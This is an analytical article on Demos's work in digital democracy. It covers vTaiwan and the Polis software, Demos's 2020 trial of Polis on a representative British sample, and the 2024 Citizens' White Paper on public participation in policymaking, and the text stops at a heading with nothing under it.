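# Demos and digital democracy: from reporting on vTaiwan and Polis to the Waves trials

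## Carl Miller's reporting on Taiwan, and how vTaiwan and Polis work (2014 to 2020)

Digital democracy is the use of online tools to give citizens a say in public decisions between elections. Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, has been one of its British advocates since about 2019. People working there have argued that technology can help large numbers of citizens find common ground on policy, and Demos has run trials to find out whether it can. Carl Miller, founding research director of the Centre for the Analysis of Social Media (CASM) at Demos, made the argument early, and he made it mostly with one foreign example: vTaiwan, a consultation process that Taiwanese civic hackers and officials began in 2015. (CASM is a research unit. CASM Technology, which supplied software for Demos's Waves trials a decade later, is a separate company.)

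Miller wrote about Taiwan as a journalist. He told the story in *Crossing Divides* for the BBC technology programme Click in October 2019. He also wrote about it for the comment site UnHerd and, in 2020, for the Guardian and the online magazine Reasons to be Cheerful. The Computational Democracy Project's *Media coverage*, a press list kept by the makers of the software, adds pieces in Wired and The Economist. None of this is Demos research, but a reader could easily mistake it for that because *We dream of a consensus-based politics* (2019), a repost of the BBC article, introduced Miller as Demos's "digital guru". Miller interviewed the people who built the system and watched one of its meetings, but he did not measure its effects. Demos's own evidence starts with its British experiment of 2020.

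### From the Sunflower protests to vTaiwan

In March 2014 Taiwan's ruling party, the Kuomintang, pushed a trade agreement with China towards a final vote without the line-by-line review it had promised. Protesters broke into the parliament and occupied it for about three weeks, in what became the Sunflower Movement. Volunteers from g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a loose community of programmers and activists who rebuild government websites in more open form, ran the internet connections and live streams. One of them was Audrey Tang, who became digital minister in 2016. In the street, other protesters organised discussions of the agreement. Barry (2016), who had walked through the protest, argued in *vTaiwan* that politicians later gave ground because the occupiers had publicly practised democracy better than the government had.

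That December, Jaclyn Tsai, the minister who handled technology law, went to a g0v hackathon and asked for a platform where the whole country could discuss policy rationally. The volunteers had one running within weeks. Its first subject was company law. Consultation opened on 1 February 2015, and parliament passed the agreed position on 1 May.

At first, vTaiwan ran on ordinary forum software. Ministries had to answer questions within seven days, and three volunteers moderated posts full time, but by Barry's account the process typically reached only tens of people per issue. Tang told Miller in a July 2019 interview, transcribed on SayIt, that when the Uber issue came up, so many people cared about it that nobody could have read and answered all the comments on a forum. Chia-liang Kao, a g0v co-founder, had already used a program called Polis to settle a quarrel among conference organisers,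 and vTaiwan adopted it.

Miller's BBC article presents Uber as vTaiwan's first test. Tang had disagreed with that description when Miller offered it in the interview, pointing to the company law as an earlier case, and Barry counts Uber as the twelfth topic. Uber was the first test of vTaiwan with Polis and a large crowd.

### The Uber case, stage by stage

Uber entered Taiwan in 2013. Its drivers did not need professional licences or the insurance that taxi drivers carried, and the company did not pay the same taxes as local firms. Passengers liked the fares, but taxi drivers were furious.

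vTaiwan began with facts. In Miller's UnHerd account, organisers put the basic history of Uber in Taiwan on a public timeline and had it independently checked, so that people would at least argue from the same material.

In the next stage, from 15 July to 15 August 2015, taxi drivers, Uber drivers, passengers, companies, unions and officials could log on to Polis, write short opinions beginning "My feeling is", and vote on each other's. Organisers invited the interested groups directly and bought Facebook advertisements to widen the mix by region and gender. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), a technical paper by the software's makers, reports close to 2,000 participants and nearly 200 statements. After moderators removed unclear, irrelevant and duplicate statements, and the software dropped people who had cast fewer than seven votes, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained.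 Other accounts give more than 4,000 participants, possibly because they include people who visited but didn't take part.

Miller's two accounts differ on how the opinion groups formed. For the BBC, he described four groups (taxi drivers, Uber drivers, Uber passengers, other passengers) that shrank to two as people drafted more nuanced statements, which suggests that disagreement was easing. For UnHerd, he described two groups, one that wanted to ban Uber and one that preferred to ride with it, and called this polarisation. The UnHerd version fits the data better. Tseng (2022), in *Algorithmic empowerment*, studied the consultation day by day and found that the software showed four groups on 15 July and two by 17 July. Those two groups were pro-Uber and anti-Uber, and they were still there at the end, so the drop from four groups to two did not mean that people disagreed less.

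The number of statements that both camps could accept did grow. The best known, with 95% support, was that the government should use Uber's arrival to push the taxi industry to improve its management and quality control, so that taxi passengers and drivers had service as good as Uber's. Others concerned passenger safety, liability insurance, registration and fair regulation. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) counted seven statements with almost universal approval.

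Those statements then set the agenda for a live-streamed meeting of officials, companies, drivers and experts. vTaiwan relies heavily on such meetings. At the one Miller attended in July 2019, on electric vehicles, the organisers had dimmed the lights, everyone ate together, and the group discussed only matters on which most people already agreed. At the Uber meeting, Tang recalled, the company's representative promised to help its drivers obtain professional licences. Uber had been surprised to learn that its drivers wanted this.

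The government acted last, pledging on 23 May 2016 to ratify the consensus points. Taxis would no longer have to be yellow. App-based taxis could operate if they did not charge less than the metered fare, and their apps would have to show the driver, the car, an estimated fare and a customer rating. Miller reports that new regulation then let Uber operate with licensed drivers and let ordinary taxis use apps.

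### How Polis turns votes into groups

Polis analyses only votes and does not process text, which is why it ran in Chinese without modification. Small and colleagues set out the procedure.

Polis builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. If a participant hasn't voted on a statement, Polis fills the gap with the average vote on that statement.

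A table with 98 columns places each person in a space of 98 dimensions, which no one can picture. Polis therefore uses principal components analysis, a standard technique that finds the directions along which people differ most, and keeps the top two. This produces a flat map on which people who vote alike appear near each other. Polis also moves people who have cast few votes outwards, because the averages filled in for their missing votes would otherwise pull them to the middle.

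Then the program looks for clusters on the map. It tries dividing the participants into two, three, four and five groups and keeps the number that best combines similarity within groups and difference between them. It changes the number of groups on display only after a new number has come out best four times in a row, to stop the picture flickering.

Flattening the votes into a two-dimensional map loses much of the variation between people. In the Uber conversation, the main direction, for or against Uber, accounted for 22% of the variation in votes, and the second, which seemed to track attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6.2%. The two camps on the screen therefore reflected a little over a quarter of the variation. Some of the rest was surely noise, but probably not all of it. Tseng argues that an early concern about the livelihoods of both taxi and Uber drivers got lost when the display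 settled into two camps. It wasn't lost entirely, since one of MIT Technology Review's seven statements would let drivers work for several fleets and platforms, which is close to the opinion Tseng saw in the first days.

Participants cannot reply to one another. Someone who dislikes a statement can only vote against it or write a different one. Tang considered the lack of a reply button essential because it gives trolls no way to draw others into an argument.

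### The consensus score

A simple count of agree votes would favour whatever the largest group likes. Polis has another measure, usually called group-informed consensus (Small and colleagues write "group-aware"). For each group, take the number of members who agreed with a statement, add 1, and divide by the number who voted on it plus 2. Then multiply the results for all the groups:

score = product over groups of (1 + agrees) / (2 + votes)

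The added 1 and 2 keep tiny samples from producing extreme values. A group with no votes contributes one half. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agree, so it lowers the score as much as a disagree does.

Suppose a conversation has a group of 60 voters and a group of 40, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Overall agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
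| X | 54 agree: 55/62 ≈ 0.89 | 4 agree: 5/42 ≈ 0.12 | 58% | about 0.11 |
| Y | 33 agree: 34/62 ≈ 0.55 | 24 agree: 25/42 ≈ 0.60 | 57% | about 0.33 |

X wins by one vote on a straight count, but Y's consensus score is three times higher. Because the score multiplies its inputs, one low number pulls it down, and strong support among the 60 cannot make up for the hostility of the 40. To overtake Y, X would need 15 supporters in the smaller group instead of 4.

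Group size has almost no effect on the score. A group of 40 can lower a statement's score as much as a group of 4,000 can, which protects minorities but also gives them something like a veto. A statement can also rank high without strong support. Y has only lukewarm support, from just over half of each group, whereas a statement with 95% agreement in both groups would score about 0.87. Each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

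### Does the design produce the agreement?

Miller argued that social media companies build their sites to hold attention, and that outrage holds attention. He concluded from Polis that a site could reward agreement instead, and that people would then compete to write statements the other side could support. "Change the information structure," Colin Megill, a founder of Polis, told him, "and you can tweak power". In *Taiwan Is Crowdsourcing an Everybody-Wins Democracy*, a piece for Reasons to be Cheerful, Miller (2020) went further and argued that the new design had exposed unity that was there all along.

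Part of his explanation is wrong. Miller wrote that Polis made divisive statements invisible. It did not. People in the Uber conversation voted on calls to ban the company, and anyone who clicked on a group could see the statements that most set it apart. Polis has since acquired a routing formula, absent in 2015, which decides how often each statement comes up for a vote:

priority = [P(agree) × (1 − P(pass)) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

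The P terms are estimated shares of all voters, and N is the number of votes so far, so new statements get a boost. E measures how far from the centre of the map a person would land by agreeing with that statement alone, and it is large for statements that divide the groups. X and Y have the same number of votes and, say, the same number of passes, but X has slightly more support overall and divides people far more sharply, so Polis would show X to more people than Y. Polis needs divisive statements to place people on the map. The consensus score is separate, and organisers can use it to sort the statements in the report.

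A weaker version of Miller's claim is still plausible. The display had a tab for opinions that the whole crowd shared, and Tang watched people notice it and start competing to appear there. It is much harder to say whether this caused the convergence, because nobody ran the Uber question on a normal forum at the same time for comparison, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that no study had examined how the different displays change what participants do.

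Small and colleagues noticed that several topics united people when worded one way and divided them when worded another. Everyone put safety first, but the camps disagreed on whether Uber drivers were safer. Everyone also wanted fair regulation, but not everyone thought Uber lacked it. Tang said openly that a statement will appeal to the other group too if it is abstract enough. Agreeing that rules should be fair leaves most of the dispute unresolved. But compulsory insurance and professional licences are specific enough for a government to write into a regulation.

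### No teeth, and a narrow crowd

In 2019 Miller conceded that vTaiwan had not yet faced an issue that really divided the country, and that an online process might exclude people less comfortable with technology. A year later he named a bigger limit, that such a process has to be "plugged into power".

vTaiwan has a mixed record of influencing government decisions. Barry reports that Tsai offered the g0v volunteers a binding consultation, in which the government would either act on each point of consensus or explain why it could not. This was a minister's promise without legal force. Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set vTaiwan up, called it "a tiger without teeth". The case of online alcohol sales, which Miller lists among vTaiwan's achievements, illustrates Hsu's criticism. About 450 people agreed on a scheme in 2016 and the government turned it into a bill, but a new administration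 then took office and withdrew every bill awaiting a vote, and the alcohol bill was never reintroduced.

vTaiwan's supporters most often quote the figure that 80% of its cases led to "decisive government action". It comes from g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*, which covers 26 cases up to February 2018 and does not define the phrase. *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, from *Plurality*, a book that Tang co-wrote, changes this to "legislative action" on 28 issues. But Tang had told Miller that only about a tenth of vTaiwan's work reached the floor of parliament. Most of it was regulation, which ministries can change themselves, so vTaiwan still had real influence, though of a more modest kind than passing laws.

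Participants were self-selected and had to be willing to put in the hours. Tang saw no fault in this, because vTaiwan was meant to find out what the people affected by a rule knew and felt, not to count them. That is a good defence for setting an agenda, but the famous 95% describes only the people who took part and is weak evidence of opinion across Taiwan. Small and colleagues remark that the Uber turnout matched or exceeded that of many opinion polls, but pollsters get their accuracy from how they choose people, and a large turnout doesn't correct for self-selection. (Demos's 2020 experiment used a representative sample.) The size of the wider following is also unclear. MIT Technology Review wrote that 200,000 people had taken part in a discussion, whereas Democracy Technologies gives 200,000 as the size of the mailing list.

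The topics were narrow too. vTaiwan dealt almost entirely with the digital economy, where the people affected were likely to be comfortable online. Kao wanted the government to try it on pensions and labour law, which mattered to far more people, but it never did.

Join, a government-run platform, reached many more people. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can start a petition there on any subject, and at 5,000 signatures the responsible agencies must give a reasoned reply. Nearly five million of Taiwan's 23 million people were on it by 2018. Join sometimes uses Polis too. In one of Miller's best examples, an argument over caning drunk drivers turned into a discussion of how to prevent drunk driving. Miller credits vTaiwan, but according to MIT Technology Review the discussion took place on Join. If that is right, the method was used beyond digital policy, on the platform that had official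 backing.

Join's wider reach came with less discussion. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung found little in-depth exchange in the petitioning process. It counted 13,853 proposals on Join by June 2022, of which 289, about 2%, had met the threshold. Agencies have to answer those proposals but do not have to agree with them.

### vTaiwan in 2025 and 2026

vTaiwan still exists, as a small volunteer group. The pandemic stopped its face-to-face meetings and participation fell. Tang had coordinated it from inside the government until 2022, then moved to run the new digital ministry, and the government named no successor. Li Vigni (2026), in *Online participation. A three-dimensional approach to study digital political platforms*, describes the process as marginalised, with half a dozen activists who meet weekly. The total stands at 28 cases, the same number that Tang's book gave. Liu and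 Chiang (2024), in *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy*, a study for that same ministry, identify the general weakness: partnerships between volunteers and governments depend on political will, and political will moves.

The volunteers now treat vTaiwan as a laboratory. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes events in 2024 and 2025 that drew about 50 people each, mostly educated and aged 20 to 40. Polis maps opinion beforehand, and language models such as ChatGPT and Claude summarise what each group thinks. People have to check the results because the models can make mistakes. In a discussion of online fraud, a model that was supposed to soften participants' wording replaced a common Mandarin term for a driver, which can also mean someone who collects cash for fraudsters, with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters". vTaiwan's *20260318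 小松* (2026), the notes from a weekly meeting on 18 March 2026, lists three people attending online and shows that a new website and work on AI governance were under way.

Some of vTaiwan's work still reaches officials. Taiwan's National Human Rights Commission included points from a vTaiwan event in its recommendations on a draft AI law. For the fraud discussion, which concerned an act already in force, the volunteers filed a petition on Join, gathered the signatures and expected a follow-up meeting in October 2025.

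## Demos tests Polis on a representative British sample (2020)

vTaiwan had relied on volunteers. In June 2020 Demos tried Polis on a sample that matched the British population. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign group for digital rights, commissioned the work. The subject was data-driven political campaigning, the use of personal data to decide which voters see which message. Smith, O’Brien and colleagues (2020), in *Polis & the Political Process*, wanted to know what the public thought of the practice, and also whether Polis was any good as a democratic tool.

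Demos said it was the first organisation in the world to run Polis with a nationally representative sample, and the software's makers repeat the claim in a case study, *DEMOS pairs Polis with nationwide representative sampling*. Others have since used Polis with representative samples. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, mentions one that the AI company Anthropic ran with about 1,000 American adults to help draft a founding document for language models.

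### The sample and the vote

Dynata, a market research firm, recruited people over one week to meet targets for age, region, gender and social class. Participants, who received a small payment, answered a short demographic survey, voted on Polis and then returned to Dynata's site. Demos asked them to vote on every available statement. Of the 1,215 people who took part, 997 returned to Dynata's site and formed the sample. Demos discarded the votes of the other 218 but kept the statements they had written.

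The 997 participants cast 33,714 votes, about 34 each, and 14% of the votes were passes. By the end of the week there were 48 statements to vote on. Participants had submitted 35 of them, and Demos and the Open Rights Group had written the other 13 as seed statements so that the first arrivals had something to react to.

An ID number linked each person's Polis votes to their survey answers, so Demos could weight the results, counting some people more than others so that the sample matched the country on gender, age, region, social grade, income, education, and vote in the 2019 election and the Brexit referendum. Education needed the largest correction, with graduates going from 40% of the raw sample to 27% after weighting.

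The sample was "representative" in the same sense as an ordinary online poll's. Weighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured, such as a willingness to fill in surveys for money, but this kind of sample is still a large improvement on recruiting participants through an open link.

### Three groups, and a popular demand

Polis sorted the participants by their votes into three groups, which Smith and colleagues named.

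- The regulators (404 people) wanted campaigns to publish their advertisements and their spending. Only 10% of them thought the existing rules worked well. They were more middle-class than the sample as a whole and had leaned towards Remain, by 48% to 34%.
- The wary (341 people) distrusted politicians and regulators alike. They favoured deregulation, and 81% doubted that the people who regulate campaigns were unbiased. They were more working-class and had leaned towards Leave, by 47% to 30%.
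- The undecideds (171 people) passed on 30% of the statements they saw, against 11% in each of the other groups. Just over half were under 35.

Another 81 people ended up in no group, probably because most of them had cast too few votes for Polis to place them.

Smith and colleagues wrote that "the public fall into three distinct groups", which is more than the software can establish. Polis starts each calculation from its previous result, so the final number of groups depends partly on earlier results. When Gelauff recalculated the groups in 112 conversations from the final votes alone, 42 conversations had a different number of groups. The new numbers were not necessarily better, but the differences show how much the number depends on the method. Recruitment may also have helped to create the undecideds. Dynata found younger people first, when there were few statements to vote on, so Polis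 had to fill in more of their votes with averages. That can't be the whole explanation, because the undecideds cast their passes themselves.

The most popular statement, written by a participant, was that facts used in campaigns needed verifying and that politicians should answer for them; 90% agreed and 4% disagreed. This would have been a real change, since no British regulator had the power to enforce accuracy in campaign claims. But the participant didn't specify who would check the facts or what would happen to a politician who failed the check. More specific proposals, such as independent approval of campaign material before publication, got less support.

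Four statements about transparency also did very well:

| Statement | Agreed | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns should follow the same rules online as in leaflets and on TV | 88% | Demos |
| Political funding should be more transparent | 84% | A participant |
| Campaigns should publish all their online advertisements | 81% | Demos |
| Campaigns using targeted advertisements should publish their spending | 79% | Demos |

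Smith and colleagues pointed out that Demos had written three of the four. They took the shortage of further ideas from participants as a sign that transparency excites people less than lying politicians do. They may be right, but the seed statements had already covered most of the subject, and moderators rejected comments that repeated an earlier point. Demos had also prompted participants to think about truth, with a seed statement that political advertisements should link to sources.

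### Whose comments got through

Participants submitted 659 comments, and 52% of them were useless, such as random letters or "this is boring". More than one participant read that statements should be clear and concise and submitted "Clear and concise". Moderators approved 35 comments, or 5%. By comparison, organisers approved about 38% of participants' comments in the conversations that Gelauff could classify.

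Much of the junk probably came from paying a cross-section of the country to take part. The people who joined vTaiwan's Uber consultation cared about Uber, but a representative sample will include people who are bored by the question. The first participant in the Demos survey submitted "I have no strong views on this subject", and almost a third of the others agreed. Demos argued, reasonably, that a national conversation has to have room for such people. Moderators could remove careless comments, but Demos did nothing to identify careless votes, so nobody knows how many there were.

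Even so, roughly 315 comments made sense, and moderators accepted only one in nine of those. They rejected repetitive comments and any they judged off-topic, such as "END IMMIGRATION", because they feared that inflammatory statements would attract more. Their choices were uneven, as the table below shows. The first two columns of figures come from Smith and colleagues, and the last is the second divided by the first.

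| Participants | Constructive comments per 100 people | Accepted comments per 100 people | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class | 24 | 3.6 | 15% |
| Working-class | 25 | 1.9 | 8% |
| Aged 16–24 | 20 | 2.6 | 13% |
| Aged 25–34 | 16 | 4.9 | 31% |
| Aged 35–44 | 23 | 1.6 | 7% |
| Aged 45–54 | 27 | 2.3 | 9% |
| Aged 55–64 | 27 | 1.6 | 6% |
| Aged 65 and over | 31 | 3.5 | 11% |

Working-class participants wrote as many usable comments as middle-class participants, but about half as many were accepted. Only about 20 comments from middle-class people and 9 from working-class people were accepted, so chance could explain much of the gap. The age pattern is more striking because people aged 25 to 34 commented least but had the most comments accepted.

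Smith and colleagues offered two explanations. Younger people arrived early, when a comment was less likely to repeat a point already made. Both moderators were also about that age, so they may have been prejudiced. Timing would explain the class gap only if middle-class people had also arrived early, which Smith and colleagues don't suggest. They recommended choosing moderators from varied backgrounds.

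The order of recruitment also distorted the votes. Someone who took part on the first day had to come back to see a statement added on the fourth, so younger people were less likely to vote on late statements. Demos weighted the sample as a whole, not the people who voted on each statement, so the voters behind any one percentage may not have matched the country even if the full 997 did. Smith and colleagues advised later organisers to recruit every age group at a steady rate throughout.

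### "Red tape" and "regulation"

Among participants, 56% agreed with cutting "red tape stopping politicians saying and doing what their voters want", and 25% disagreed. Only 32% agreed with less regulation of data-driven campaigns "to make campaigning more efficient", and 48% disagreed. Demos had written both statements. Even fewer participants, 28%, agreed with a participant's version, that politicians should be free to say what they like, and 58% disagreed.

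Smith and colleagues concluded that opinion on deregulation was malleable and depended on how the idea was phrased. Wording clearly matters, but these statements also differ in substance. The first is about what politicians may say and do in general and mentions voters' wishes, while the second is about one campaigning technique. A proper test of wording would change only the words and show each version to a random half of the sample.

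Wording could just as easily inflate support for regulation. The seed statement on publishing advertisements included an argument for doing so, that campaigns then "can't get away with" telling different voters opposite things, but no drawbacks. Smith and colleagues also warned that people are more likely to agree with a statement than to disagree with its opposite. Gelauff found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, although this may partly be because people write things that others will like.

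This tendency may also explain why the wary, oddly, supported both cutting red tape and abolishing political campaigns altogether. Smith and colleagues suggested that people who think campaigns don't work would see no point in regulating them and no loss in ending them. That is possible, but half of this group also agreed that they had no strong views on the subject, so some may simply have been pressing "agree".

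Participants gave conflicting answers about targeted campaigning, which leaves room for selective reading. Open Rights Group announced the results in *Democratic Innovations* (2020), where its project officer Pascal Crowe said that the public did not want campaigns to target them. Indeed, 62% agreed that profiling people from their online data should be illegal, but 55% also agreed that targeted campaigns didn't bother them much because they could make up their own minds.

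### Deliberation or a new kind of poll

Smith and colleagues described Polis as "a tool built for deliberation" and acknowledged that this was an odd description of something that does not allow dialogue. Like Tang, they argued that barring replies keeps trolls out, and they added that it lets people express an unpopular view without fear of abuse. Statements are also anonymous, so voters cannot tell whether an organiser, an expert or another participant wrote one, and have to judge it on its merits.

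The objection is that participants don't have to learn anything or answer an argument. In its literature review, printed in the same report, the Open Rights Group describes the members of a citizens' panel as people who "reason together". The June 2020 participants read a short neutral introduction and then a series of statements of up to 140 characters. They heard no expert evidence and gave no reasons. By contrast, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), a chapter about a platform built at Stanford University, describes groups of 8 to 15 people talking to one another live.

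Gelauff found that the median first session on Polis lasted about four minutes and that around 8.5% of participants came back for another. Demos's paid participants may have stayed longer. But a statement disappeared once they had voted on it, and Demos did not ask the same questions before and after, so the results cannot show whether anyone changed their mind.

James Sweetland, a research trainee at Demos, argued in a post for the Social Research Association that Polis came much closer to a focus group than a survey does. But a focus group has a facilitator who can ask people why. Smith and colleagues noticed that no participant suggested regulating the parties that buy data services as well as the companies that sell them. A facilitator could have raised that idea for the group to discuss.

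The exercise was a useful kind of poll, in which the respondents wrote some of the questions. Participants proposed abolishing campaigns and brought up a fixed limit on spending, which won majority support in all three groups. The exercise was also quick and, according to Demos, affordable, whereas citizens' panels are expensive. But it measured the opinions people already had and did little to develop them.

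### Polis in the Renew Normal inquiry

Demos used Polis again in Renew Normal, its inquiry into life after Covid-19. The project aimed to involve up to a million people, according to Power to Change's *People’s Commission on life after Covid-19 launched* (2020). Mackenzie and Sweetland (2020) reported in *Rebooting Britain* that it had involved more than 50,000 by that December. Demos ran ordinary representative polls to measure support for ideas, and Polis surveys to look for ideas that opposing camps shared.

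For its Polis survey on misinformation, Demos went back to using volunteers, sharing the link on social media and its mailing lists. By the time Sweetland wrote about it, 751 people had cast 27,252 votes and submitted 288 comments. Participants fell into groups of 592 and 106, and 60% of the smaller group would not trust public health officials' recommendations about Covid-19. Sweetland found the quality of the comments "incredibly high", in contrast to the random typing in June. The volunteers had more to contribute, but Sweetland made clear that their votes could not show how common a view was in the country.

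Demos' *Build Back Stronger* (2021), the inquiry's final report, presents Polis results for all its subjects except inequality. For each of these subjects, it describes two groups and calls the statements they shared "bridges of empathy".

| Subject | Where the groups divided | What they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Key workers | Travel discounts and cheaper gyms and pools for key workers | Opposition to higher unemployment benefits for key workers than for others |
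| Trade | Whether Britain should avoid relying on other countries (91% against 28%) | Keeping out goods made by exploited workers (about 90% of each) |
| Remote working | Whether government should encourage it | Employers should help with the costs of working at home |
| Online life | How far government should regulate content | The internet was a positive force in their lives |
| Volunteering | Public money for community-led services | Volunteers should not replace essential services |
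| Green space | Turning roads into green space | A preference for living near green space, even if shops are further away |

At least three of these surveys, on key workers, online life and volunteering, were open to anyone through the project's website. Demos still described the key-worker results as the views of "the public", although it had emphasised representative sampling a few months earlier.

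Because both groups in the key-worker survey rejected special benefits for key workers, Demos advised the government to concentrate on low pay in general, in the private sector as well as the public. For this recommendation, Demos could also draw on a representative poll, in which 71% said they would accept higher taxes and prices in return for better pay and conditions for low-paid workers. The share was similar among Conservative voters (70%) and Labour voters (72%).

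## The Citizens' White Paper and the case for collaborative democracy (2024 to 2026)

After its Polis surveys, Demos itself drew policy recommendations from the results. In 2024 it asked the government to involve members of the public in government policymaking. *Citizens' White Paper* (Levin, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) set out how to do this. Demos wrote it with Involve, a charity that runs public participation exercises, and published it on 22 July, less than three weeks after Labour won the general election. A white paper is normally a government's statement of its own plans.

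Demos calls its aim collaborative democracy, in which politicians, experts and citizens make policy together. Practitioners often rank public participation on a five-step scale: inform, consult, involve, collaborate and empower. Levin and colleagues ruled out "empower", which would let citizens make the final decision. They wanted ministers to decide after hearing the public's considered advice.

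For the Citizens' White Paper, Demos and Involve interviewed seven former or shadow ministers and ten current or former senior civil servants, held a workshop with 14 more civil servants, and polled 2,073 adults. They also held discussions with 34 members of the public, grouped by how often they voted. Most of the recommendations came from a two-and-a-half-day design sprint with 22 civil servants, academics and practitioners. The paper lists no ordinary members of the public at the sprint, which is odd because it argues that policies fail if the people affected don't help to design them. Demos and Involve run exercises of the kind they recommended, so they had an interest in the recommendations as well as experience of the subject.

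### What participation is supposed to fix

The interviewees complained that officials were remote from the people their policies affected. Only 12% of the most senior civil servants worked outside London. Departments tended to consult the same few organisations, and well-organised campaigners got more attention than everyone else. Fear of bad headlines discouraged officials and ministers from trying anything new. Politics was too unstable for long-term work, with three prime ministers and five chancellors between 2019 and 2024.

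Bringing in members of the public would plainly widen the range of people involved in policymaking, but it is harder to see how it would make politics more stable. A minister who fears bad headlines may not want 100 strangers discussing unfinished policy.

One of the two kinds of help Levin and colleagues had in mind was practical knowledge. In 2020 the government launched a £1.5 billion scheme of grants for insulation and low-carbon heating, then scrapped it six months later. Small builders had found the accreditation too complicated for such a short scheme, and households had found the grants hard to get. Levin and colleagues argued that talking to both groups beforehand could have prevented the failure. That is plausible, but it supports consulting builders and applicants rather than a random sample of the country.

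The other kind of help is judgement about values and sacrifices, for which a cross-section of the public makes more sense. Six parliamentary committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020. Its members recommended higher prices for frequent and long-distance flights and a ban on new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2035. People who have studied a problem will evidently propose measures that require some sacrifice from them, though a minister can't infer from this how everyone else will react.

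The Citizens' White Paper argued for involving the public in some decisions, but not all. In its poll, 74% thought the public should be involved in decisions on public services and 70% in moral questions, but only 45% in international or defence issues. The paper advised that a national assembly should take a subject that people care about and that the governing party's manifesto has not already settled. Ministers should also be genuinely open to different answers.

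### Six methods, without Polis

Levin and colleagues recommended six methods. The costs below divide their budget for each method by the number of exercises it would pay for.

| Method | Who takes part, and for how long | Suited to | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' panel | Usually hundreds or more, in a standing body with changing membership | Long reforms, such as the health service | £1.6–2.4 million a year for a national panel of 100; £100,000–200,000 for a department's |
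| Citizens' assembly | 100–200 people, for at least 30 hours | Deadlocked or moral questions, such as assisted dying | £800,000–1.2 million |
| Citizens' jury | 12–24 people, usually for 2–4 days | Controversial questions on a smaller scale, such as local housing | £80,000–150,000 |
| Deliberative workshop | 24 people or more, for any length of time | Everyday policy, at any stage | £80,000 |
| Co-design workshop | About 20 people, including officials, staff and service users | Problems that cut across a service, such as neighbourhood policing | £100,000 |
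| Community conversations | From 20 people to hundreds, in informal settings | Hearing from groups that officials often miss | £40,000 |

Departments could combine these methods. For example, Levin and colleagues suggested improving trust between police and communities by holding community conversations in several areas, interviewing officers of different ranks, and then bringing both sides together in a co-design workshop. The process would take three to four months.

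Levin and colleagues left Polis and similar tools out of the six. They called these tools excellent for collecting ideas and reactions, but said they "do not yet enable genuine public dialogue or consideration of trade offs". Demos had described Polis as deliberative in 2020, but their later judgement fits that year's experiment better. Levin and colleagues saw more promise in Decidim and Citizen Space, software that organisers can combine with meetings.

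Tactics also played a part. Castell explained in *Demos and Involve have written a recipe for participatory policymaking* that she and her co-authors could have promoted technology for mass participation but chose a "sober, well evidenced roadmap" that national government would find achievable. Some officials were already interested in the technology. The Civil Service blog's *Empowering people unlocking democracy's superpower* (2024), published three months before the White Paper, named Polis and the government's own Collective Intelligence Lab as new ways of engaging the public.

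### Nine recommendations

| Recommendation | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A citizens' panel of 100 for each of the government's five mission boards | Announce in first 100 days, act in year 1 | £8–12 million |
| 2. A standing pool of at least 2,500 citizens from which to draw panels | Announce in first 100 days, act in year 1 | £500,000–700,000 |
| 3. A central hub of expertise, with money to match departments' spending | Announce in first 100 days, act in year 1 | £1.5 million |
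| 4. At least three national citizens' assemblies | From year 1 | £2.4–3.6 million |
| 5. Training, senior champions, guidance and exercises across departments | From year 1 | £7.9–11.8 million |
| 6. Guidance on involving citizens in select committee inquiries | From year 1 | £800,000 |
| 7. A duty on teams preparing bills to consider participation | From year 3 | Nothing extra |
| 8. Citizens' help in checking how laws have worked | From year 3 | £800,000 |
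| 9. Independent standards, in time set by a new public body | Advisory board in year 1, new body later | Not costed |

Labour had organised its programme around five "missions", such as economic growth and clean energy, each with a board to oversee it. The panels would advise these boards. Organisers would fill the pool by sortition, a lottery balanced to match the population, and draw each panel from it. Members would meet for 16 days a year, partly online, and new people would regularly replace them so that they didn't turn into "mini civil servants". Panels would help to rank priorities, work through conflicts between policies and later judge whether the policies had worked. They could not change the aims in Labour's manifesto.

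National assemblies would have a more formal route to ministers. The prime minister and cabinet would choose the subject, Parliament would approve the plan, and independent specialists would run the meetings. The government would reply to the recommendations within three months, give reasons for rejecting any of them, and report on progress after 12 and 36 months. Levin and colleagues set no such deadlines for the mission panels and left open exactly how the panels would relate to the boards.

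The Citizens' White Paper puts the total cost at £21.9–31.2 million in year 1, to come from existing budgets for consultation and policy research. That is too high for a single year on the paper's own timetable, because it includes all three assemblies, although only one was due in year 1, and the checks on past laws, which were due in year 3 or later.

### Would people turn up?

In the poll, 63% said they would be likely to accept an invitation. Involve's launch announcement, *New Citizens' White Paper calls for greater Public Participation in Policy Making*, says this was higher than the 52% turnout at the election. The White Paper gives turnout as 59.8%. The lower figure is presumably a share of all adults, not only registered voters.

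Whichever figure is right, the comparison is weak. Turnout measures how many people voted, while the poll measures how many said they would probably do something. The poll also described an easier task than the ones Demos proposed. It offered "a few evenings", with payment and expenses, whereas a mission panel would take 16 days a year and a national assembly would take eight days.

Among people who did not plan to vote, 43% said they would be likely to accept. Levin and colleagues took this as a sign that participation could reach non-voters. That may be right, but this group was less willing to accept than the rest of the public, so organisers would have to work harder to recruit them, and a lottery balanced by age and sex does not correct for the difference.

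The proposals needed far less than 63%, though, because a pool of 2,500 is about one adult in 20,000. The poll is good enough evidence that organisers could fill the pool.

### Responsibility and trust

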